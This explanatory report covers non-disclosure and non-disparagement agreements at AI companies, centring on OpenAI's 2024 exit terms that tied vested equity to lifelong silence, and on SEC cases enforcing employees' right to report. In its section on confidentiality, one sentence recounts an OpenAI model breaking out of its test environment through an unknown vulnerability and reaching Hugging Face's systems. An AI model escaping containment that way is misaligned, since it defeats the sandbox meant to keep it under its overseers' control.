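# Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements at AI companies and the right to report to regulators

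## The agreements, the regulator and the people involved

Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements limit what current and former employees may say about a company. Employers throughout the United States use them. They matter more than usual at companies that build advanced AI, because staff there often learn of a model's dangers before outsiders do, and because many hold equity valuable enough that the threat of losing it could keep them quiet.

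The dispute over such agreements has centred on OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. It began in 2024 with the exit papers that OpenAI gave departing staff, which the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. Whistleblowers then complained about OpenAI's agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law on shares and other investments. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, publicised their complaint and later introduced a bill to protect AI employees who report dangers.

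### What each contract restricts

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person from revealing information that the other party calls confidential. Many employers require employees to sign one as a condition of employment, according to the entry *nondisclosure agreement* in IRMI's insurance glossary, and the duty commonly continues for some time after the job ends. An NDA can cover much more than product secrets, including personnel decisions.

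A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, even with public or true information. Employers usually ask for it when an employee leaves, and IRMI's *nondisparagement clause* notes that it frequently has no time limit. Some clauses are mutual, so the company may not criticise the employee either. The law firm Jaburg Wilk warns clients that a statement can breach the clause without being false, defamatory or even mean-spirited, and that a remark to friends or family may count.

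A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) restricts sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, even when it repeats what is already public. If a newspaper reports that an AI company cut short the safety tests on a new model, a former employee who repeats the criticism online without adding to it breaks a non-disparagement clause but not her NDA, since anyone could already read what she posted. An engineer who admiringly describes an unreleased model to a friend at a rival firm breaches his NDA without disparaging anyone.

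A general release is a signed waiver of legal claims against an employer, usually given on leaving. It does not by itself stop anyone from talking. If the former employee in the example signed one, she probably could not sue over a dismissal that she considered discriminatory. She could still file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination. According to a summary of the agency's guidance on Mondaq, a legal news site, a person keeps that right even after releasing all claims.

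In practice, these terms come together. The EEOC's *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* treats the release as part of a severance agreement, the contract that sets the terms of a departure, and includes a sample. In Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023), a lawyer says of the non-disparagement clause, "I’ve never seen a release agreement that didn’t include it." In return for signing, the employee normally gets severance pay, which American employers often have no duty to offer. She can turn it down without losing anything she already had, unless the company makes her forfeit something she has already earned if she doesn't sign.

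Jaburg Wilk says that someone who breaks the promise can be sued, and may have to repay the money they received and pay damages for any harm the company can prove. In Arizona, where a breach counts as a contract claim, it says they may also have to pay the other side's legal fees.

A carve-out is wording that exempts certain speech, such as reports to regulators, from a contract's restrictions. With a carve-out for government agencies, the former employee could send her criticism to the SEC but still could not post it publicly. Some contracts use a looser form called a savings clause, which the law firm Dorsey (2023) describes as a statement that nothing in the agreement is meant to impede the employee's rights under a given law. In practice, an employee must already know those rights to understand what the clause protects.

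Courts have had to decide whether laws restricting NDAs also cover non-disparagement clauses. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, describes a settlement that barred one plaintiff from making disparaging statements to the news media, government offices, police departments or members of the public. After she gave a television interview, her former employers went to court. A 2019 amendment to New Jersey's anti-discrimination law restricted secrecy terms in such settlements, but the trial judge read it as covering only non-disclosure and confidentiality agreements, and ruled that she had broken the non-disparagement clause. A later ruling held that the law did void the clause.

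### Equity, vesting and tender offers

AI companies pay their technical staff partly in salary and partly in equity, an ownership or profit interest in the business. The company grants a number of units, which vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years. If a grant of 4,000 units vests evenly over four years, an employee who leaves after two years keeps 2,000 units and forfeits the rest. Those 2,000 units would be worth $420,000 at $210 each, the price in a sale that OpenAI arranged in December 2024.

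Employees have to sell their equity before they can spend that money. A Google DeepMind researcher paid in the stock of Google's parent company, Alphabet, can sell vested shares on the open market. A private company's shares don't trade there, and the company usually restricts private transfers, so its staff mostly wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell their equity to investors. The company decides whether to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. In the December 2024 sale, Goldman (2024) reported, roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell to the Japanese investor SoftBank at the fixed price. Only stock units more than two years old qualified, and the sellers had a short deadline.

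Later sales were much bigger. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, described a plan that became a $6.6 billion sale that October. More than 600 people sold shares, for an average of about $11 million each, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by HODL FM. OpenAI had capped each seller at $30 million, and more than 75 reached the cap, so about an eighth of the sellers received about a third of the money. In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at an $852 billion valuation, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Anthropic ran its own tender offer in April 2026, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026).

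Former employees were among the sellers in all three of the OpenAI sales. People who have left may therefore depend on the company, sometimes for years, for the chance to sell their equity, and that gives the company leverage over them that an ordinary former employer lacks.

An employee's equity can be worth far more than their salary. Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, which is small compared with later payouts. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages almost $44 million each, though early staff surely hold far more than recent hires. Company equity must be most of what many of these employees own.

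A public listing reduces a company's control over its shareholders' stock only gradually. Anthropic's filing set the earliest dates on which holders of restricted shares could resell them, so not everyone could sell on the first day of trading (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). OpenAI remains private, but it filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

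### The SEC and companies without listed shares

The SEC oversees the sale of securities, a legal category that includes shares, bonds and many other investments. It requires companies that sell them to the public to publish their finances and risks, and it brings cases against those that mislead investors.

Much of the evidence for such cases is inside the company, in emails and test results that no outside examiner sees. Congress learned this from two disasters. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article that argues for stronger protection, traces the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the "corporate code of silence" at the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act to the 2008 financial crisis. Dodd-Frank led the SEC to adopt Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities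 violation. The act also set up payments for tips that lead to large penalties.

Securities law applies to any sale of a security, on or off a stock exchange, so it covered OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 even though neither had listed stock. A private company that raises billions from investors is selling securities. Exemptions free it from public filings but do not allow it to deceive buyers. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed its shares, with defrauding investors. Anthropic acknowledged the same body of law while still private. When it announced its draft filing in June 2026, it stated that it would sell securities only in accordance with the registration requirements of the Securities Act of 1933.

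A warning about an AI model can fall within the SEC's remit if, for example, a company has told investors that it tests its models thoroughly and an employee knows that it does not. If a model is dangerous but no one has misled investors, the SEC may have nothing to enforce.

### Four audiences for a warning

An employee with a concern can take it to managers and the board, to a regulator, to Congress or to the public. Contracts and whistleblower protection laws may each permit one of these and forbid another.

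Managers and directors can act fastest, since they can delay a product the same day. Telling them reveals no secret because the information already belongs to the company, but they may be the people whose decision is in question. Agreements can also restrict what people say to colleagues. A hospital's severance terms, quoted in Taft's *NLRB Rules That Non-Disparagement and Confidentiality Provisions in Severance Agreements*, barred departing employees from making statements to the employer's staff or the general public that could "disparage or harm the image of Employer".

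A regulator can demand documents, impose penalties and study a confidential file without publishing it, but it can act only on matters that the law assigns to it. Congress can look into a wider range of matters. Its committees can summon witnesses, and its members can change a law that has proved too narrow, but they cannot fine a company for breaking one. The public, reached through a journalist, an open letter or a post, has no formal power. Even so, Sayidali and her co-authors write that OpenAI backed down over Kokotajlo's equity in the face of media coverage, while the law offered little protection.

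One document can pass through several of these channels. The whistleblowers' letter about OpenAI, dated 1 July 2024, was addressed to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that legally protected whistleblowers also gave the letter to Grassley's office, which shared a copy with the Associated Press after the Washington Post broke the story. A lawyer assessing whether the letter's senders had been free to speak would have to consider the agency, the senator and the newspapers separately.

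### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, and AI companies have more than most. Trade-secret law protects valuable information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An employer that let staff discuss its training methods freely could lose that protection and the lead those methods gave it. Signed NDAs are a common way for an employer to show that it took those steps.

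Security is another reason for confidentiality. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Details of how a company stores its weights, or of flaws it has not fixed, are useful to a thief. Sayidali and her co-authors describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw this would have had good reason to alert the government without publishing the method.

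Lawyers for employers add that the law should weigh such interests instead of presuming against them. The National Labor Relations Board, which protects employees' right to act together over their working conditions, ruled against the hospital's terms in 2023. McDermott Will & Emery objected in *NLRB Attacks Confidentiality Clauses in Employee Releases* that the board had failed to balance employees' rights against the employer's. The firm relied on a 1965 Supreme Court opinion, under which interference with those rights is unlawful only when it outweighs the business justification. Dorsey's account of the board's position in the same year allows for confidentiality terms that have a legitimate business reason.

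These arguments support NDAs much better than they support non-disparagement clauses. A promise not to repeat a published criticism does not protect trade secrets or model weights. It can end a dispute, which may be worth paying for when both sides are bound and the employee is free to refuse. The need for secrecy also does not justify a ban on speaking to a regulator that can keep the information confidential. It applies most strongly to public disclosure, where a company's security does conflict with an employee's ability to warn people.

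### Timeline, May 2024 to November 2026

OpenAI's exit papers became public in May 2024. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and in July the press reported the complaint to the SEC. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that includes protection for whistleblowers, took effect in January 2026. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as Grassley's bill in an amendment to the annual defence bill. On 5 November 2026, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) and Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) covered a protest by Google DeepMind employees over restrictions in their contracts. Under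 terms that Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November, its shares were due to begin trading on the Nasdaq the next day.

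## How OpenAI tied vested equity to silence

OpenAI's exit terms became public on 17 May 2024, in the week that both leaders of its long-term safety team resigned. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that the agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

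Five days later Piper published a second report in Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and the site posted several of them. They include three that linked equity to silence: the letter OpenAI sent to people who resigned, the exit agreement, titled General Release, and parts of the agreement governing Aestas, the holding company for staff equity.

Business Insider had reported that OpenAI paid a base salary of $300,000 and granted around $500,000 a year in "profit participation units", the form its equity then took. On those figures, equity made up more than 60% of an employee's pay.

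### Sixty days to provide a release

In its letter, OpenAI (2024) confirmed the resignation and told the employee that their units would stop vesting on their last day. To keep the units that had already vested, the employee was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days".

OpenAI traced this requirement to the unit grant agreements, the contracts that gave staff their equity. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) contains a matching term in Section 7.5(c). If a departing member did not deliver a general release within 60 days, their units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero", effective the day they left. They also had to return any distributions (payments from the holding company) that they were not entitled to because of the cancellation. On paper, the word "shall" made the cancellation automatic.

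Section 7.5(c) required a general release of claims about matters up to the person's departure. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI write the document. An employee who read these terms on joining might not have worried, because someone with no plan to sue OpenAI would lose little by giving up those claims. The agreement excluded a few rights from the release, including rights over anything that happened after the person left, but it did not mention a right to criticise the company.

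### The promises inside the General Release

Departing employees received a document with 25 clauses, including a broad waiver of claims that extended to retaliation and whistleblowing. Under clause 1, the only thing they got for signing was to keep the units that had already vested.

In clause 14, the non-disparagement clause, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause had no end date, which is why Piper could describe it as lifelong. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and equity holders, so a former employee could have breached it by disparaging one of the company's investors.

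Clause 12 defined confidential information broadly, to include policies, staffing, practices, contract provisions and "philosophies" as well as trade secrets and computer programs. Former employees needed the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose any of it.

The non-disparagement wording is a little narrower than a ban on all criticism. A researcher who published a sober paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's safety tests could have argued that she had not calculated it to harm anyone's reputation. But she would have had to argue this before a private arbitrator in San Francisco, paying half the cost of the arbitration and, if she lost, OpenAI's legal fees too. Under clause 11, if OpenAI established a breach, it could also recover whatever it had given her under the agreement, expressly including equity. Her equity therefore stayed at risk after she signed, for as long as the promises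 lasted.

Under clause 10, the employee promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", and could share them only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. If one of those people talked, the employee was liable. In Piper's account, merely acknowledging the agreement was a violation, but clause 10 covers the terms and the settlement amount, and does not expressly forbid anyone to admit that the agreement exists. Vox eventually posted three versions of the exit papers, and the wording may have varied. In practice the difference is small, because a former employee who explained that she had promised not to criticise OpenAI would have been disclosing a term. Outsiders therefore had no way to know whether a former employee who stayed quiet was content or bound by a contract.

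The release did contain exceptions. Clause 5 allowed the employee to file charges with any state or federal agency and to give it information, and clause 14 preserved rights that the law does not let people sign away. But clause 5 also made the employee give up any money that an agency might recover on her behalf, and clause 14 required her to notify OpenAI's human-resources department promptly in writing if a court or agency ordered her to speak. The whistleblowers' complaint that July concerned whether terms of this kind break securities law.

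### Seven days to sign

Employees had 60 days to provide a release, but the General Release itself became void if they did not sign it within seven days. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after a week. This left employees very little time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a contract that could determine whether they kept equity worth millions of dollars.

When one employee asked for another week to sign, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and added, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book."

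The two time limits did not match. An employee who received the release on her last day and let it lapse a week later still had more than seven weeks under the Aestas agreement to deliver one. But she needed OpenAI to issue a new copy or accept different wording, and the representatives offered neither in the emails Vox quoted. Clause 9, meanwhile, required her to acknowledge that she was signing voluntarily, without duress, and that she had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

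Most of the former employees gave in, according to Piper.

### Shutting people out of share sales

After one man declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead threatened to stop him from selling them. In later documents, it told him that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events or other liquidity opportunities" that it sponsored while it remained private.

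Being unable to sell equity in a private company is nearly as serious as having it cancelled. Under the Aestas agreement, OpenAI staff could not transfer their units without the company's consent. Section 7.9 let the holding company's manager decide who could take part in a tender offer, how many units they could sell and at what price. Someone barred from selling $1.7 million of units would have to wait for a stock-market listing or a share of the profits, and the agreement's first page warned that the company might never make a profit. Piper pointed out that OpenAI could exclude such a person from tender offers and still truthfully say it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

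The agreement gave the company two further powers over people who had left. One was to buy out a former employee's interest at any time, with or without their consent, for cash equal to its fair market value. They would then miss any later growth, which could be a large loss. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) put OpenAI's valuation in a February 2024 staff share sale at $86 billion, about a tenth of what it had reached by August 2026.

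Section 7.5(d) went further and let the company cancel vested units outright, but only those of members it had removed for particular reasons, some of them technical, such as having too many beneficial owners. Vox's summary, that the company could reduce to zero the holdings of any employee it terminated, was therefore too broad. Oddly, disclosing information in breach of the agreement was a ground for removal but not, on its own, for cancellation. However, one of the reasons that did allow cancellation was very broad. The company could remove a former employee if it decided in good faith that their continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests, and a company could easily reach that view of a prominent critic.

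Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used the lock-out or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change", which fell short of a commitment. Newsio (2024), relaying a CNBC report from June, described growing concern among current and former staff about whether they would be able to sell. Goldman reported that current employees would have priority over former ones that December if too many people wanted to take part in the SoftBank sale.

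### Why lawyers called the terms unusual

OpenAI's version of the usual exit agreement was strange because it offered to let departing employees keep their vested equity in return for silence. Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law, and one of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

A contract generally needs consideration, meaning each side gets something from the other that it did not already have a right to. Ordinary severance, such as three months' pay ($75,000 on a $300,000 salary), meets that test. In return for signing OpenAI's release, an employee received only the units she had already earned. Piper compared this arrangement to a company taking back salary it had already paid.

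*Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI cannot legally attach new terms to employees' vested units without giving new benefits, because employees already have a right to those units. The post acknowledges that OpenAI's employment contract might define "general release" more broadly than usual, that the law presumes people have read and understood whatever they sign, and that OpenAI might have offered some extra benefit to make the exchange valid.

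OpenAI could also have argued that staff accepted the units on terms that required a release when they left, so signing one only met an existing condition. This is a reasonable defence of the waiver of claims, but a much weaker defence of the promises of silence and secrecy, because Section 7.5(c) mentions neither. To enforce those promises, OpenAI would have had to persuade an arbitrator that a right to approve the form of a release included a right to add other promises to it.

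When the man who sought legal advice challenged the scheme, OpenAI did not defend it and instead turned to the threat over share sales. This suggests the company had some doubts about its legal position, though companies also change their approach to avoid a dispute.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his work included forecasting AI progress. He quit in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", and refused to sign the exit papers. He stood to lose vested equity that he valued at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the amount at about $2 million. The figures may differ because units in a private company have no daily market price.

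Kokotajlo roughly estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth $1.7 million, the family would have had at most about $300,000 without it.

If he had signed, he would have kept the units, but he could have turned them into cash only in a sale that OpenAI controlled, and he would have risked losing them each time he criticised the company. By refusing, he expected to lose all of them. He remained free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he was hired still prevented him from publishing internal test results to show that the company was reckless. If he had instead been offered ordinary severance of $75,000, he could have kept the same freedom by giving up less than a twentieth as much money.

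Kokotajlo also put his equity at risk before he knew what he would want to say. He told TIME that he wanted the "freedom to speak up", but when he left he had nothing specific in mind. By early June he was one of the organisers of the "Right to Warn" letter and was telling the New York Times that OpenAI's safety protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down, and that the company was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI. OpenAI had by then released former staff from the standard non-disparagement promise, so it would no longer have stopped him even if he had signed it. But in April he could not have known that the company would release anyone from it.

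His decision is weak evidence of what an ordinary employee would do. He was prepared to forfeit nearly everything his family owned, and most people in his position signed.

### What the executives signed, and what they knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May, a day after the first report. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", and wrote that it should never have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

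The documents that Vox obtained carry the signatures of four executives.

| Signatory | Document | Relevant terms |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Separation letter, 2024 | A release within 60 days as the condition for keeping vested units |
| Jason Kwon, as general counsel | The same letter | The same condition |
| Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | General Release, 2024 | Vested units in return for a signature; non-disparagement and secrecy; recovery of equity after a breach |
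| Sam Altman, chief executive | Aestas agreement, 10 April 2023 | Cancellation of units without a release; company control of tender offers |

A signature shows that someone approved a document and had the chance to read it, and the law usually holds people to what they sign even if they didn't read it. OpenAI relied on the same principle when it had departing staff acknowledge that they had read the General Release and understood its consequences. By that standard, Altman and his colleagues were responsible for the terms. But Altman's statement was about what he knew, and he could be responsible for a clause without knowing about it.

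Altman's signatures are weak evidence on that point. He signed the Aestas agreement three times, once for the manager and twice on behalf of members. But the cancellation term is on page 51, in dense legal language, and chief executives sometimes sign long agreements without reading every page. He may never have noticed the term, or he may have known about it without knowing that staff were using it to obtain promises of lifelong silence. "This was happening" could refer to the term itself or to how staff used it.

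It is harder to believe that Kwon did not know. The separation letter is short, the 60-day requirement has its own paragraph, and he signed as general counsel, the company's top lawyer. Yoon signed the same letter and ran the department that handled departures. Lightcap signed a longer document, but its first clause sets out the exchange of vested units for a signature. None of this proves what any of them was thinking, but they would have had to be quite inattentive to miss such prominent terms.

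By Kwon's account, the team caught the provision about a month before his message, which would have been roughly the second half of April. Piper dated the email that refused an employee another week only to "this spring", so it is unclear whether OpenAI was still pressing people to sign after it had noticed the problem.

Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly, and Kwon sent a statement apologising for the distress. Drafts and emails from the time might settle the matter. Even by Altman's own account, he did not know about a threat to his employees' earned pay that had been in the company's documents for about five years.

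### The memo of 23 May 2024

OpenAI retreated in stages. On 20 May, *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* (Davies, 2024) reported that the company was changing its exit contract. On 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg. The next day, OpenAI wrote to its former employees.

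NBC Los Angeles (2024) published parts of the memo, in which OpenAI acknowledged that it might have told the recipient to sign a release containing a non-disparagement provision to keep vested units. The company said it had not cancelled those units and would not do so, whether or not the recipient had signed. It also promised not to enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms the recipient had signed. (Non-solicitation terms are typically promises not to poach a company's staff or customers.) A spokesperson said that OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

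OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. The General Release that Vox published binds only the employee, so anyone who had signed that form was freed. The people still bound had presumably negotiated their own terms and were probably more senior than most.

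OpenAI had some reason to keep the mutual clauses, since both sides had gained something from them. But it could have released the former employees while remaining bound itself. Senior people are likely to know more than most about how the company makes decisions.

Neither NBC Los Angeles nor Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had released people from confidentiality duties or offered to restore the legal claims they had waived. Piper called the new commitments a huge step forward from Altman's first apology. She also noted that OpenAI had not promised to keep share sales open to people who criticised it or refused to sign.

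### A threat, with no known cancellation

OpenAI says that it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and neither Vox report identifies a person whose units it cancelled. People often say, mistakenly, that the company took equity away from those who would not sign, and Kokotajlo's case probably explains much of the confusion. Piper's first report stated that he "had to surrender" a large sum to leave without signing, and at the time he believed that he had given it up. But he left in April, and his 60 days had not run out when OpenAI sent the memo on 23 May, so his case cannot show whether the company would have cancelled his units.

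OpenAI's denial is still hard to reconcile with its own agreement. The company said it did not take away vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". Under Section 7.5(c), those people should have lost their units automatically after 60 days. If any of them passed that deadline, OpenAI must have decided not to apply the term while still warning other departing staff about it. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood its first denial as a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

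The leaked papers show that OpenAI threatened to cancel vested equity, in formal documents and in emails to individual employees, but they do not show that it ever cancelled any. The people it threatened could not have known that OpenAI would not carry out the threats, and most of them had signed by the time it publicly said so.

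## The right to communicate with the SEC

OpenAI's General Release let departing employees give information to government agencies but made them give up any money an agency might recover for them. The SEC has penalised other companies for similar terms under Rule 21F-17(a), which OpenAI's whistleblowers cited in their 2024 complaint. The SEC (2011) adopted this rule and 16 others on whistleblowing, which all took effect on 12 August 2011.

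### What the rule forbids

The rule is one sentence long in the official online text, eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It says no person may "take any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible violation of securities law. Its two examples of impeding someone are enforcing a confidentiality agreement and threatening to enforce one.

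The rule's wording, "no person", is much broader than "no employer". It binds private companies as well as listed ones, and it binds executives personally. Because the rule protects any individual, a company can also break it through an agreement with a customer or an investor.

"Any action" is also broad. Both of the rule's examples involve a company using a contract against someone, but the SEC treats merely including a restrictive clause in a contract as an action. On that view, a company can break the rule on the day an employee signs, before she has anything to report.

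The rule covers only communications with the SEC about possible violations of securities law, so it probably does not help an employee who wants to report a dangerous model when no one has misled investors. Because the rule covers "possible" violations, it protects someone who reports a suspected fraud and turns out to be wrong. It does not cover reports to Congress, other agencies or newspapers.

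According to Norris McLaughlin's *Armored to the Brink*, SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce supported a 2022 settlement with the security company Brink's but repeated an earlier warning that the SEC has authority only over interference with communications to the SEC itself. Companies that settle often adopt a carve-out for every government agency, which is more than the rule requires, so a company that has never settled has no duty under the rule to offer one that broad.

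The rule exempts confidentiality agreements about the legal representation of a client, so a company can generally still hold its own lawyers to secrecy about their advice. A second paragraph of the rule allows SEC staff to talk directly to an employee who has contacted the SEC, without asking the company's lawyers for consent.

### Permission, notice and damages

The SEC brought its first case over a confidentiality agreement in April 2015, against KBR, a Houston engineering company. KBR's investigators had witnesses in internal inquiries sign a statement at the start of the interview. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the statement barred witnesses from discussing the interview or its subject without prior authorisation from KBR's law department, and they could lose their jobs if they did. A witness would have needed permission from KBR's lawyers to report an accounting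 fraud at the company to the SEC.

KBR paid $130,000 and added an exception to the form that lets employees report possible violations of federal law to any government agency without asking the law department or telling the company afterwards. It also agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact its US employees who had signed the old version since August 2011.

The next year the SEC objected to a requirement that employees notify their company before disclosing information. BlueLinx, an Atlanta distributor of building products, had revised its severance agreements in mid-2013, nearly two years after the rule took effect. The new terms barred departing employees from disclosing confidential information unless the law required it. Even then, they had to notify the legal department in time for BlueLinx to seek a court order limiting the disclosure. The terms made no exception for voluntary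 reports to the SEC. The SEC reasoned in *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016) that employees had to choose between identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers and risking their severance pay. About 160 people signed agreements with these terms, which also included an award waiver, a clause in which the employee gives up any payment for a tip. BlueLinx paid $265,000.

Brink's behaved worse than either of them. On 3 April 2015, two days after the KBR order, a partner at an outside law firm emailed the company's lawyers a memo about the order, recommending that companies consider adding a carve-out to their employment agreements. About a week later, the Brink's lawyers in Texas who handled contracts for rank-and-file staff revised the standard confidentiality agreement but left out the carve-out. They also added a clause requiring an employee who breached the agreement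 to pay $75,000 in liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance) and the company's legal fees.

Brink's legal team in Virginia added a whistleblower exemption to the executives' severance agreement in January 2017 and sent a copy to the company's legal team in Texas. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022), the Texas team did not add an exemption to the general confidentiality agreement until April 2019, more than a year after Brink's learned of the SEC's investigation. Brink's was hiring 2,000 to 3,000 people a year in the United States, and virtually all of them had to sign the confidentiality agreement. The $400,000 penalty was slightly more than Brink's could have demanded from five employees under its damages clause.

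### Awards and award waivers

Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to pay a person who voluntarily gives it original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The payment is between 10% and 30% of the money collected. A tip that leads to a smaller penalty usually earns nothing.

These awards may be less attractive to an AI researcher with a lot of equity to lose. For a whistleblower to receive the roughly $1.7 million that Kokotajlo expected to lose, the SEC would have to collect about $5.7 million from her tip at the highest award percentage, or $17 million at the lowest. She could also wait years for the money or never get any.

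In a 2010 report that the SEC quoted in the BlueLinx order, a Senate committee called the minimum payout to whistleblowers "a critical component" of the programme, because people would consider it when deciding whether to take the "enormous risk" of reporting fraud.

An award waiver leaves an employee free to report but takes away this payment, which the SEC treats as impeding her. BlueLinx's agreements combined an award waiver with a notice requirement, but later cases involved the waiver alone. Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska, left departing employees the right to take part in government investigations "but not the right to recover money damages" or other individual relief from an agency, according to the National Law Review. The SEC (2023) announced a $225,000 penalty. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating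 Whistleblower Protection Rule* reports that 22 people had signed the agreements.

Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, used similar wording. Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing employees, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, signed agreements to get severance pay. The agreements expressly allowed them to file a charge with the SEC but required them to waive any resulting award. Foot Locker paid $148,000 under the SEC order *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026).

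There is a reasonable argument that award waivers don't impede anyone. To impede someone normally means to put something in their way, and an employee who would report fraud out of conscience is just as free to do so after signing. She also received severance in exchange. Some of these clauses probably began innocently. In a discrimination case, any money the EEOC wins for a former employee comes from the employer, so a company that has paid to settle her claims has good reason to ask her not to collect twice. Foot Locker's clause listed the EEOC, the SEC and the Justice Department together, as if the same reasoning applied to all three.

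It does not apply to the SEC's awards. The SEC pays them from a government fund, so a waiver does not reduce the penalty the company owes. The company can benefit from the waiver only if fewer people report. The waiver also leaves the whistleblower with all the burdens of reporting, such as legal fees and a damaged career, and removes the payment that Congress offered to offset them. I think the SEC's position is stronger, though no court seems to have decided the question.

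### Partial exceptions and savings clauses

A company can ban contact with regulators in one document and permit it in another. Guggenheim Securities, a New York broker-dealer, did this from 2016 to 2020. Its compliance manual "strictly prohibited" employees from initiating contact with any regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department, and employees confirmed every year that they had read it. They also had to follow the parent company's code of conduct, which from July 2016 included a savings clause saying that no company policy was intended to stop anyone from reporting a possible violation to the government, with or without notice.

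The manual also told employees that when two policies differed, they should normally follow the stricter one. Without that instruction, the savings clause seems to cancel the ban. The SEC (2021) found that Guggenheim had broken the rule, and the firm paid $208,912. The SEC did not discuss whether the savings clause would have been enough on its own. A company that put the ban and the savings clause in the same document, without such an instruction, would have a better defence. Even so, an employee who reads a specific ban backed by discipline and a general assurance about her legal rights will probably obey the ban.

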